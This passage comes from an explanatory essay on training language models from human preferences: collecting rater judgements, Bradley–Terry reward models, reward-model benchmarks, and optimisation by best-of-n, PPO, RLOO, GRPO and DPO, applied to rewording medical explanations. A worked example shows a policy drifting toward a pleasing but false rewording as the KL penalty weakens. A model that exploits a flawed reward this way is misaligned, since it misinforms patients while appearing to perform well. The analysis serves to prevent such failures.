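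The most relevant result for rewording comes from tasks where the answer should use only information in the input, such as summarising a given text. InstructGPT models added other information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Because the comparison is with the original GPT-3, some of the improvement may come from the written examples used in the first stage of training.

Some of the remaining mistakes plausibly came from the labeling. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed several factors. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspect the reward model learned to reward it on matters that are not uncertain too. InstructGPT also accepted false premises, offering several theories about why people should eat socks after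 meditating. The researchers thought its training prompts contained too few questions like this.

The reward also did not quite match the final evaluation, because the labelers' priorities changed between the two. During training, they put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and avoiding harm first, which was what the researchers really cared about.

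#### What got worse

Reinforcement learning made the models worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including two of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), one of choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag), and one of translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability in return for behaviour that people prefer.

They mixed ordinary next-word training on the pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This reduced all the performance losses and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's without lowering labelers' preference for the answers. The models still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD 2.0 and translation. A stronger KL penalty worked less well because it lowered the reward considerably and didn't fully restore reading comprehension. Anyone training a model to reword explanations should probably test for a loss of reading comprehension,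 since a model with weaker comprehension will have trouble restating its source.

### Does preference training only change style?

After InstructGPT's success, people disagreed about what the training had changed. *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* gave one side's view a name, the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a fairly small set of good examples should be enough for that later training.

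A good deal of evidence fits this view. Five thousand human choices were enough to change GPT-2's style, and adding more did not help. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The model could answer questions about computer code even though code was rare in its feedback data, so it seems unlikely that the labelers taught it to program. It also got worse at reading comprehension and translation, which makes it hard to describe the training as a general gain in ability.

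Later models show a similar pattern. Lambert prints answers to the same question from two versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model. One version had only imitated examples, while the other had also been trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model using comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. He judges the information in the two answers to be similar, but the DPO version's answer is longer and full of headings and numbered lists. He also quotes Alibaba's Qwen team, which found in 2023 that DPO raised human preference scores but lowered benchmark results.

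Lambert nevertheless thinks the superficial hypothesis is wrong, for two reasons. The first is that style matters more than the word "superficial" implies, because how a text presents information affects how people learn from it. This is hard to dispute for rewording, since its whole purpose is to change style.

His other reason is that training after pretraining can greatly improve a model's measurable abilities. The developers of the small open model OLMoE raised its average on common benchmarks from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged. His more recent examples involve much more computing. DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model that works through problems step by step, used about 147,000 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning, roughly 5% of its total. The developers of Olmo 3.1 Think, from late 2025, extended one reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 processors.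 By 2026, he reports, single experiments on how such training scales could take up to 100,000 processor hours.

These examples are strong evidence about training after pretraining in general, but weak evidence about training on human preferences. DeepSeek R1 and Olmo 3.1 Think improved mainly through rewards from a program that checks whether answers are correct, for instance in mathematics, and these rewards don't depend on labelers' preferences. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, with a smaller gain in ability. He adds that the developers of Olmo 3 chose a version that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over the versions with the highest chat scores, which suggests that preference scores and ability do not reliably rise together.

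The better evidence that human feedback changes more than style is the content of the trained models' output. Human feedback raised the number of accurate forum summaries GPT-2 wrote from 6 to 26 out of 30, though it did so by teaching the model to copy. The 2020 reward model could detect when two people in a story had been swapped. The two Tülu 3 answers also differ in substance. The first lists control of prosthetic limbs among the uses of human feedback, while the second omits it and adds recommendation systems. A single pair proves little, because any model's answers vary between samples, but by a strict standard of meaning preservation the second answer is not a restyled version of the first.

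The argument goes in circles partly because "content" can refer either to what a model says or to what it is able to do. Preference training clearly changes the first. There is much less evidence that it adds to the second, at least in language models that have already read most of what they will ever know. (The robot that learned a backflip from comparisons did acquire a new skill, but it had no pretraining to draw on.)

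Training on preferences for style will change the claims in a text unless something in the reward protects them, as the example of the smiling constable showed. The model probably also needs to be able to paraphrase accurately before this training starts. Lambert expects lighter recipes for specialising a model to mainly draw out abilities it already has, and a project on rewording would most likely use such a recipe. GPT-2 could not paraphrase reliably in 2019, and training on human feedback led it to stop paraphrasing.

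## Collecting judgements and training the reward model

Few studies have trained a model to reword explanations using human comparisons, so a team trying this would have to borrow its procedure from work on simplification, summarising and general assistants. Most of the important decisions come before training. The team has to choose source explanations, produce several rewordings of each, find people to judge them (raters) and decide what to ask the raters. The reward model then learns from the raters' answers, including their mistakes.

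### Sources and candidates

The source texts should resemble the explanations that the finished model will be given, and each needs a description of its intended reader. It also helps to include plenty of passages where a small edit can change the meaning, such as those with figures, negations or conditions like "unless". Without them, raters rarely see an altered claim to reject, so the reward model has few examples of such rejections to learn from.

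The team should set some sources aside for testing at the start, along with all their rewordings, because a test on new rewordings of a familiar source would partly measure memory. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took a similar precaution with *RewardBench 2*, a test set for reward models. About 70% of its prompts were unpublished questions from chatbot users, and the researchers checked for overlap with twenty common evaluations.

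Candidate texts are harder to get right, because two samples from one model, given the same request, often make the same points in the same order and differ mainly in length. Raters then have little else to choose by, and a preference for length is known to cause trouble later. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) gets more variety by having four language models simplify each source text. A team could also vary the request, asking once for counts of people instead of percentages and once for a version that starts from an everyday comparison. Pairing candidates of similar length also helps.

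Some candidates should be wrong on purpose. Malik and colleagues instructed models to make subtle errors for the factual part of their test set. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes a related method for requests with a checkable constraint, such as starting every sentence of a poem with the letter g. A model writes one poem with the constraint in its instructions and one without, and the first becomes the preferred answer to the constrained request. The same method would work for a constraint such as "Keep every figure in the source".

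The drawback of using outside models and planted errors is that, according to Lambert, comparisons work best when the texts come from the model in training or a closely related one, though he adds that this need isn't well documented. A reasonable compromise is to take most candidates from the model in training and use outside models and planted errors for the rest, but the proportions are a guess.

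### Readers and experts

Researchers mostly ask experts or crowdworkers to judge simplified texts. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024) instead tested texts on their intended readers. Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) used the preferences of people with intellectual disabilities as training data in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization for Personalizing German Automatic Text*.

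The intended reader is the best judge of whether a text is clear, but often can't tell whether it is true, as with rewording B. A doctor can check B, but is a poor judge of what is clear to a patient, since rewording C may look clear to someone who uses "positive predictive value" every week. Readers should therefore compare the rewordings for clarity, and experts should check each one against its source.

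Experts cost more, but a team may not need many of their judgements. *Eeyore* (2025), which trained a language model to imitate people with depression, collected 317 comparisons from ten mental health professionals and kept 250 after removing low-confidence ones. These comparisons were used in a final step, after an earlier round of preference training without expert labels, so the paper doesn't show that 250 comparisons are enough by themselves.

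Experts can also make the same mistake as each other. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, warns that all the raters may agree on a mistaken judgement because people share biases. The confusion in B is this kind of mistake, and it is common even among medical professionals. Experts should therefore have the worked calculation in front of them, however well they think they know it.

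### What to ask the raters

Raters who see A, B and C without the source could easily pick B as the best, since nothing in B reveals the error. B's sympathetic opening may also help it. Lambert lists "prefix bias", in which the start of a text has an outsized influence on the choice.

With the source on the screen, a careful rater can see that a 9% chance has become a 90% chance, but raters can answer "Which is best?" without checking the source. If the form asks separately whether the rewording changes, drops or adds a claim, the rater has to check, and B fails on that question.

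Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, give good reason to ask separately. They collected model-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did misrepresenting information from the request, the closest thing in the study to a failure of meaning preservation. The researchers didn't compare raters who could see the source with raters who couldn't, so the claim that B would win with the source hidden is still a plausible guess.

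An assertive tone made the errors harder to catch. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully annotated some of the outputs themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and misrepresentations than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts. B's "That means you are 90% likely to be ill" is similarly assertive.

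Raters' answers to separate questions still influence each other. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed some raters a text that a model had written for a different request. The raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it down for factual accuracy, although the mismatch had no bearing on accuracy. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it affect how they judge the details. This is another reason to have one group answer the meaning question and another compare clarity.

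The instructions can make the meaning question more concrete by listing the source's claims. The source about the test makes four: 1% of people have the disease, the test detects 90% of cases, it gives a false alarm in 9% of healthy people, and a positive result means about a 9% chance of disease. A keeps all four, partly as counts. B keeps the second, drops the first and third, and replaces the fourth with a false claim. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a looser criterion called adequacy, under which a text must not omit important information, change facts or add unsupported ones. Raters could disagree about which information in an explanation is important, and a list lets the instructions specify this in advance. *Bridging the Gap* notes that underspecified instructions can leave raters judging a slightly different task from the one intended.

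The team also needs a rule for combining the answers. One option is to rank any rewording that preserves the claims above any that alters one, and use clarity to decide the rest. This puts A first, C second and B last. C ranks above B, even though B is easier to read, because a patient who can't understand C will probably ask somebody about it, while one who believes B has no reason to ask.

### Comparisons, ratings, comments and AI judges

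Most teams train on comparisons. According to Lambert, raters often choose from a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with either five points and a tie in the middle or eight points and no tie. Anthropic's early work used the eight-point scale, then reduced the answers to a winner and a loser for training. An "equally bad" option is useful for rewordings, because if both texts tell the patient "90%", a forced choice rewards one of them. The experts in *Eeyore* rated 1.9% of pairs equally bad and 16.1% equally good.

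Rating qualities separately makes it easier to see why a text did well, but raters disagree about those ratings too. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rate the same answer from 0 to 4. Helpfulness ratings differed by two points or more in 43% of cases, and correctness ratings did so in 42%, although correctness sounds more objective. In MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons, raters preferred opposite answers in 46% of cases. Disagreement is therefore common in both formats, but these figures can't be used to judge which is more reliable, because the texts and the measures of disagreement differ.

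Written comments carry the most information but are more complicated to collect. Corrections may be the most useful kind of feedback for rewordings. If an expert corrects "90%" to "9%" and changes nothing else, the two versions differ in a single fact, and the corrected one is clearly better.

Human judgements of text are expensive. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data company costs about $500,000, typically with delivery over six weeks, and expects a good part of the early batches to be unusable. By contrast, a 2017 estimate for five thousand comparisons of video clips was $36. Teams that use another language model as the judge often give it a written list of criteria, called a rubric.

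*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI judge a library of criteria, reference answers, checklists and checking programs. The judge selects the ones that suit the case, records evidence under each criterion, and only then decides. For a rewording, the source would serve as the reference and its claims as the checklist. Chen and colleagues report that this judge consistently outperformed ordinary AI judges. Even without such a library, AI judges come close to reward models on general tests. When Malik and colleagues published RewardBench 2, the best AI judge scored 82.1 on it and the best reward model 84.1. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that judges which reason at length are costly to run.

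A poor list of criteria can make an AI judge less accurate. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that a small AI judge scored 56.5 on RewardBench 2 without a list and 51.3 with one it had written itself. Someone who understands the subject should write the list for rewordings, or at least check it.

AI judges also do less well when the right answer depends on the reader. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict individual users' preferences. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area, and bigger models weren't consistently better. So it seems sensible to have an AI judge compare every rewording with its list of claims, have experts audit a sample of those checks, and let readers judge clarity.

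### From choices to scores

Raters produce winners and losers, but the optimisation step needs a number for each text. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each text a hidden strength p, a positive number, and makes the chance of winning a comparison equal to the text's share of the total strength:

P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

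If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, raters should choose A three times out of four. A neural network's output can be negative, though, so the formula replaces each strength with the exponential of a score r, which is always positive:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the form that reward models use:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

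The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to 0.5, large positive numbers to nearly 1, and large negative numbers to nearly 0. The 2017 experiments used essentially the same formula.

A reward model trained mostly on judgements from hurried raters might give A a score of 1.2, B 1.8 and C 0.3. B scores 0.6 higher than A, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers B to A is 0.65. A scores 0.9 higher than C, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to C is 0.71. B scores 1.5 higher than C, which gives a predicted chance of 0.82 that a rater prefers B, even if nobody ever compared those two.

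#### Learning from a surprising label

Now an expert checks the source and labels A as better than B. The reward model had given that outcome a probability of only 0.354. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln(sigmoid(1.2 − 1.8)) = −ln(0.354) = 1.04

If the expert had preferred B, the loss would have been 0.44.

The loss uses a logarithm because the aim is to find the scores that make the whole set of labels most probable. The probability of many independent labels is the product of their separate probabilities, and a logarithm turns that product into a sum, which is easier to work with. The minus sign turns maximising into minimising. Lambert notes that averaging the raw probabilities would be a different objective. The logarithm also produces a large loss for confident mistakes, such as 4.6 for a label to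 which the model assigned a 1% probability.

To reduce the loss, training pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, here 0.65. If A already led B by 3 points, the push would be only about 0.05. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Training changes the network that computes all the scores, so correcting one pair also shifts the scores of other texts, and many labels like this one could teach the model to detect altered figures in general.

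#### What a score means

The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would give 11.2, 11.8 and 10.3, but the gaps, probabilities and loss would stay the same. A score of 1.8 therefore doesn't measure quality on an absolute scale, and zero doesn't separate acceptable rewordings from unacceptable ones. Because raters compare rewordings of the same source, the loss doesn't make scores comparable between sources. A rewording that scores 1.8 for one source may be worse than one that scores 0.5 for another, and the best of three false rewordings can have a high score.

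The gap between two scores reflects how lopsided the vote was. If seven raters in ten prefer B to A, the best-fitting lead for B is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, whatever the reason for their choice. The formula doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do, so B still scores higher if only three raters in ten notice that it is wrong by a factor of ten.

Giving each text one score also assumes that everyone ranks the texts the same way. Suppose 60% of the raters are patients who prefer A to C, and 40% are statisticians who prefer C. If the reward model's input doesn't identify the reader, its best fit scores A 0.41 higher than C for everyone, and the policy will then learn to write A for statisticians too. Wang and colleagues argue that single scores in general erase disagreement that often has a clear structure. For rewording, a simple partial remedy is to include the description of the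 reader in the reward model's input.

The reward model's input must also include the source. Lambert's standard reward model takes the prompt and the answer together as input and computes its score from the network's internal representation at the last token. If the team supplied only the rewording, the model could not learn to compare it with the source, even if the raters had compared the two carefully.

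Lambert reports that most teams train the reward model on the comparisons only once, since repetition encourages memorising. Malik and colleagues found that more passes can help. Eight of the 18 best reward models they trained were trained on the data twice.

### One overall score or several

A reward model can output separate scores for qualities such as meaning, clarity and tone, which a formula then combines. ArmoRM, a widely used example, learned from 569,000 samples, each rated on only some of 19 qualities.

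There is little evidence that this makes a reward model more accurate. Wang and colleagues trained one version of their model on the ArmoRM data and another on 273,000 plain comparisons. Averaged over five benchmarks, the first scored 66.2 and the second 65.8. The comparison isn't controlled, because the amount and kind of data differed along with the format, but it gives little sign of a large advantage.

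The better argument for separate scores is that they let the team control the weighting. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, A scores 1 for meaning and 0.6 for appeal to the reader, B scores 0.1 and 0.9, and C scores 1 and 0.1. With equal weights, A comes first with 0.8, and B comes last with 0.5. If meaning counts for only a fifth of the total, B wins with 0.74 to A's 0.68. A single overall score has a weighting built in that nobody chose. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that raters without guidance would give meaning a small weight. With separate scores, the team can change the weights without collecting new labels, or give no reward to a text that fails on meaning.

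Scoring each quality separately requires more answers per text, and some of those answers will be unreliable. In the same study, agreement between raters was 0.94 for refusals but 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For rewordings, I expect agreement on whether the meaning is preserved to be closer to 0.64, unless the raters have a list of claims to check.

### Checks before training the policy

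The simplest check is how often the reward model picks the same winner as a rater on the sources set aside at the start. Disagreement between raters limits this accuracy, though the limit can be higher than their rate of agreement. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues matched the labelers' choices about as often as the labelers agreed with each other, close to 73% of the time. It may still have had room to improve, because two raters who disagree may both be noisy, while a model that always predicted the majority view would have only one noisy rater to match. If every pair were equally contentious, 73% agreement between raters would allow an accuracy of about 84%. If just over half of the pairs were toss-ups and the rest unanimous, the limit would be 73%. To find out which is closer to the truth, the team needs several judgements on at least some of the pairs.

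*OSReward* (2026) describes about 90% accuracy as a common minimum in practice for a reward model used in training. However, the paper concerns computer-use tasks, and no reward model could reach that accuracy with labels as noisy as those of Ouyang and colleagues.

A model that estimates its own uncertainty can help a rewording team decide which pairs of texts to send to an expert. Wang and colleagues' model produces a spread of scores for each text. On one test of helpfulness, it chose correctly in 80.8% of pairs. When the researchers set aside the 30% of pairs with the most uncertain scores, it chose correctly in 88.1% of the rest.

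#### Changing one fact

A reward model can have high overall accuracy and still miss an altered claim, the failure that matters most here, because few pairs in an ordinary sample differ mainly in one claim. The team should build such pairs itself. It can take rewording A, change the final "9%" to "90%", and count how often the reward model scores the original higher. Other versions might reverse who has the disease, delete a "not" or drop the healthy group. Stiennon and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the people in a summary.

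Another useful test uses pairs that differ in style but not in meaning. Malik and colleagues include questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. The scores of A, B and C fail both requirements, because A and C are both accurate but 0.9 apart, and the inaccurate B scores above them both.

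#### What current benchmarks show

RM-Bench tests for the same weakness on a larger scale. As *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it, the benchmark plants errors in answers and varies how polished they look, so that a reward model does well only if it values substance over style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces these results, in per cent:

| Reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Average |
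|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 42.1 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5 | 49.3 | 64.7 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 80.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| The same model, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

The first two models did worse on the hard pairs than the 50% expected from guessing. The second had led the original RewardBench, an older test, when it came out, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). The newest models largely avoid the problem on this benchmark, but 40 million pairs is far more than any rewording project will collect. Such a project would do better to start from one of these models and train it further on its own comparisons.

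RewardBench 2 is harder because each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, except in the section on ties. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The highest score for factual errors in the 2025 paper was 87.2%, so that model chose an inaccurate answer about one time in eight. Two language models labeled the answers as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers checked only some by hand, so part of the remaining gap may come from labeling errors. Neither benchmark tests whether a rewording suits a particular patient.

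A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and scores on their own benchmark predicted the quality of the picks well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good ones.

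The policy's results depended more on whether the reward model came from the same model family. Reward models built on a different version of Llama often failed to improve the policy, even when they had top benchmark scores. Results also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. For rewording, this means starting from a model in the policy's family and training it on the same kinds of source explanation as the policy.

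## Optimising the language model against the reward

Once a team has a reward model, it can train the language model to write texts that score well. The scores are only partly right, though, so the usual objective also charges the policy for moving away from the reference model:

objective = average reward − beta × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over all the texts the policy might generate, of the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the policy's probability for a text divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every text.

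### The best possible policy

A short calculation gives the policy that perfect training would produce. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of writing text y, ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The sign Σ means a sum over all possible texts. The objective is then

Σ π(y) r(y) − beta × Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / ref(y))

Because r(y) equals beta × ln(exp(r(y)/beta)), the two sums combine into one:

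−beta × Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / (ref(y) exp(r(y)/beta)) )

This would be a KL divergence, except that the quantities ref(y) exp(r(y)/beta) don't add up to 1. Call their total Z. Dividing each one by Z gives a proper set of probabilities:

π*(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

The objective now equals beta times ln(Z) minus beta times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the policy that maximises the objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the same formula in *Direct Preference Optimization* and credit it to earlier work.

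Suppose the model can write only the three rewordings of the positive test result. The reference model writes the plain, correct A 30% of the time, the wrong but kindly B 10%, and the technical C 60%. The hurried raters' reward model scores them 1.2, 1.8 and 0.3. At a beta of 1, A's weight is 0.3 × exp(1.2), or about 1.00. B's is 0.60 and C's is 0.81, so their sum, Z, is 2.41 and A's new probability is 1.00 / 2.41, or about 0.41.

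| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Best policy at beta = 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| Best policy at beta = 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.87 | under 0.01 | 1.72 | 1.75 |

As the penalty weakens, the policy more often produces B, the rewording that raters liked but that misinforms the patient. The average reward more than doubles between the first row and the last, while the chance of a correct rewording falls from 90% to 13%. B becomes more likely than A when beta drops below about 0.55. The probability of A never exceeds about 43% at any value of beta, because B has the highest reward and the penalty can only limit how far the policy follows the reward.

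The result also depends on the reference model. If better supervised fine-tuning had produced a reference model that wrote A 60% of the time and C 30%, the optimised model would write A 66% of the time at a beta of 1. At a beta of 0.2, it would still write B 77% of the time. If the reference model gives a text zero probability, the optimised model does too, whatever the text's reward.

As in training the reward model, only the gaps between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score scales the weights and Z equally. Halving all the gaps has the same effect as doubling beta, so a beta that works with one reward model may be far too weak for another with larger gaps.

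A real model can write far more texts than anyone could score, so nobody can compute Z or π* directly. Practical methods either search among a few samples or adjust the policy step by step.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest method does not train the policy. For each request, the reference model writes n rewordings, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. In the example, the program returns B if at least one sample is B, which has probability 1 − 0.9^n. It returns A if the samples include an A but no B, which has probability 0.9^n − 0.6^n. With four samples, it returns A 53% of the time, B 34% and C 13%. With 16 samples, it returns B 81% of the time. Drawing more samples therefore does much the same damage as weakening the penalty.

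Researchers had long used the formula ln(n) − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. For 16 samples it gives 1.84, while the true divergence in the example is 1.62. The gap grows with n because the formula rises without limit, while the true divergence can't exceed ln(10), or 2.30, its value when the program always returns B. The formula is close to the true value when every possible text is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the samples.

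*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that best-of-n, though simple, has nearly the highest possible win rate against the reference model for a given KL divergence from it. A win means getting a higher reward, so the result is reassuring only if the reward is accurate.

For every request, best-of-n sampling with 16 samples generates roughly 16 times as much text as a single response, and all of it must then be scored. Rafailov and colleagues call this impractical even for moderate n, and they found that the benefit levelled off at 128 samples on a dialogue task. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, presumably because their customers will pay for the extra computing.

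A team can instead fine-tune the model to imitate the highest-scoring samples, so that it needs the extra samples only during training. This is called rejection sampling, and Lambert reports that successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more samples per request. The method discards the rest of the samples, so the model can't learn from them what to avoid. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, added random noise to the rewards and found that it harmed this kind of imitation much more than a method that learned from every sample.

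Even a team that plans to train the policy should run best-of-n sampling first. Experts can read the highest-reward outputs at n = 4, 16 and 64, and if these become less accurate as n rises, the team should fix the reward before training.

### Proximal policy optimisation

OpenAI's three early studies on text all used a more elaborate algorithm, which became the standard choice for RLHF. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced it, and researchers shorten the name to PPO. One round works as follows:

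1. The policy writes rewordings for a batch of source explanations.
2. The reward model scores each finished text, and the program subtracts beta × ln(π(y)/ref(y)) from the score.
3. A value model predicts the result from the text so far. The advantage is how far the actual result exceeds this prediction.
4. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

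The advantage matters more than the reward because a reward of 1.2 is good only if the policy usually scores lower. In the example, the reference model's average reward is 0.72, so at the start of training A has an advantage of 0.48, B of 1.08 and C of −0.42. B therefore gets the strongest push upwards.

As B becomes more common, its deduction grows. At a beta of 1, when B has risen from 10% to 25%, the deduction is ln(2.5), or 0.92, which cuts B's reward from 1.8 to 0.88. At that point A and C also come to 0.88 after their own adjustments, so no rewording has an advantage any more and training settles at the best policy in the table.

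#### The value model and clipping

The value model is usually another copy of the language model, with an output that estimates, after each token, what the final reward will be. PPO uses these estimates to give different words different credit. Rewording B is accurate up to "it catches 90% of people who have the disease", and the false claim comes in the next sentence. With a sound reward, a good value model's estimate would drop at that sentence, and PPO would discourage those words in particular. With the hurried raters' reward, the estimate might well rise there.

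According to Lambert, PPO usually takes one to four training steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the texts. PPO tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and uses clipping to stop rewarding further change in the same direction once the ratio leaves a set range, for example 0.8 to 1.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 when the batch was generated, PPO stops pushing the probability up once it passes 0.12. If the probability had mistakenly fallen to 0.07, PPO would still push it up.

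Clipping compares the policy with its own recent version, while the KL penalty compares it with the frozen reference model. If beta is low, the policy can still move far from the reference model through many small clipped steps.

#### Adjusting beta during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that two GPT-2 training runs with the same beta can drift by quite different amounts, so in some experiments they set a target KL divergence and let the program adjust beta. The program computes the relative error, (measured KL − target) / target, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies beta by 1 plus a tenth of the result. If the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the error of 0.5 is cut to 0.2, and beta rises by 2%.

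Adjusting beta to meet a target makes runs easier to compare, but the target doesn't measure accuracy. In the three-rewording example, a target of 1.75 would bring beta to 0.2 and move the policy to B. Lambert reports that most current software uses a fixed beta instead.

PPO's main drawback is the amount of memory and tuning it needs. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The algorithm also has many settings, and tuning them takes experience. Even a limit on length needs care, because the reward model scores unfinished texts unpredictably. Lambert's solution is to score only finished texts and give the others a fixed penalty.

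### RLOO and GRPO

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that language models don't need most of PPO's machinery. PPO's designers wanted to prevent the erratic updates that occur when a program starts out behaving randomly. After supervised fine-tuning, a language model already behaves sensibly and puts most of the probability at each step on a few tokens. In their experiments, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and switching it off did no harm. Training also went better the less it relied on the value model's estimates of unfinished texts.

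REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) treats the whole text as one action and calculates a baseline without a value model. The policy writes several rewordings of the same source, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. The name comes from REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm, and from leaving each rewording's own reward out of its baseline.

Suppose the policy writes A, B and two copies of C, with rewards of 1.2, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.3. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. For A, that average is 0.8, so its advantage is 0.4. B's advantage is 1.2, and each copy of C has an advantage of −0.8.

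*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also compares texts within a group. It subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.9, from each text's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, about 0.64. The advantages are about 0.47 for A, 1.41 for B and −0.94 for each C, in the same proportions as RLOO's. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and its standard form applies the KL penalty as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward.

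Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences between scores from a learned reward model. Suppose four rewordings score 1.20, 1.21, 1.19 and 1.20. A lead of 0.01 corresponds to a predicted preference of barely more than 50%. But the standard deviation is also tiny, so the text that scores 1.21 gets an advantage of 1.41, the same as B's in the group above. GRPO then reinforces that text just as strongly, although the difference is probably noise. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, and Lambert shows that its advantages then match RLOO's up to a constant factor.

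Length can also distort the result. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each text, so a token in a long text affects the update less than one in a short text. A long bad rewording is therefore penalised less per token than a short bad one. Other versions average over all the tokens in the batch, which gives long texts more influence overall.

RLOO and GRPO save memory and trouble by doing without a value model, but they need several samples for each source, and they give every token in a text the same advantage. B's accurate sentence about the 90% detection rate is therefore reinforced or discouraged exactly as much as the false claim that follows it. PPO assigns credit more finely, but the reward model judges only complete texts, so that credit is an estimate, and Ahmadian and colleagues found that it didn't help.

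### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns straight from comparisons and needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples during training. By a strict definition it is not RLHF, since it involves no reinforcement learning, but it aims for the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by reading the formula for π* backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

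r(y) = beta × ln(π*(y) / ref(y)) + beta × ln(Z)

The last term looks fatal, because nobody can compute Z. But the Bradley–Terry formula, which turned comparisons into scores, uses only the difference between two rewards. For rewordings A and B of the same source, Z is the same, so beta × ln(Z) appears in both rewards and cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = beta × ln(π*(A) / ref(A)) − beta × ln(π*(B) / ref(B))

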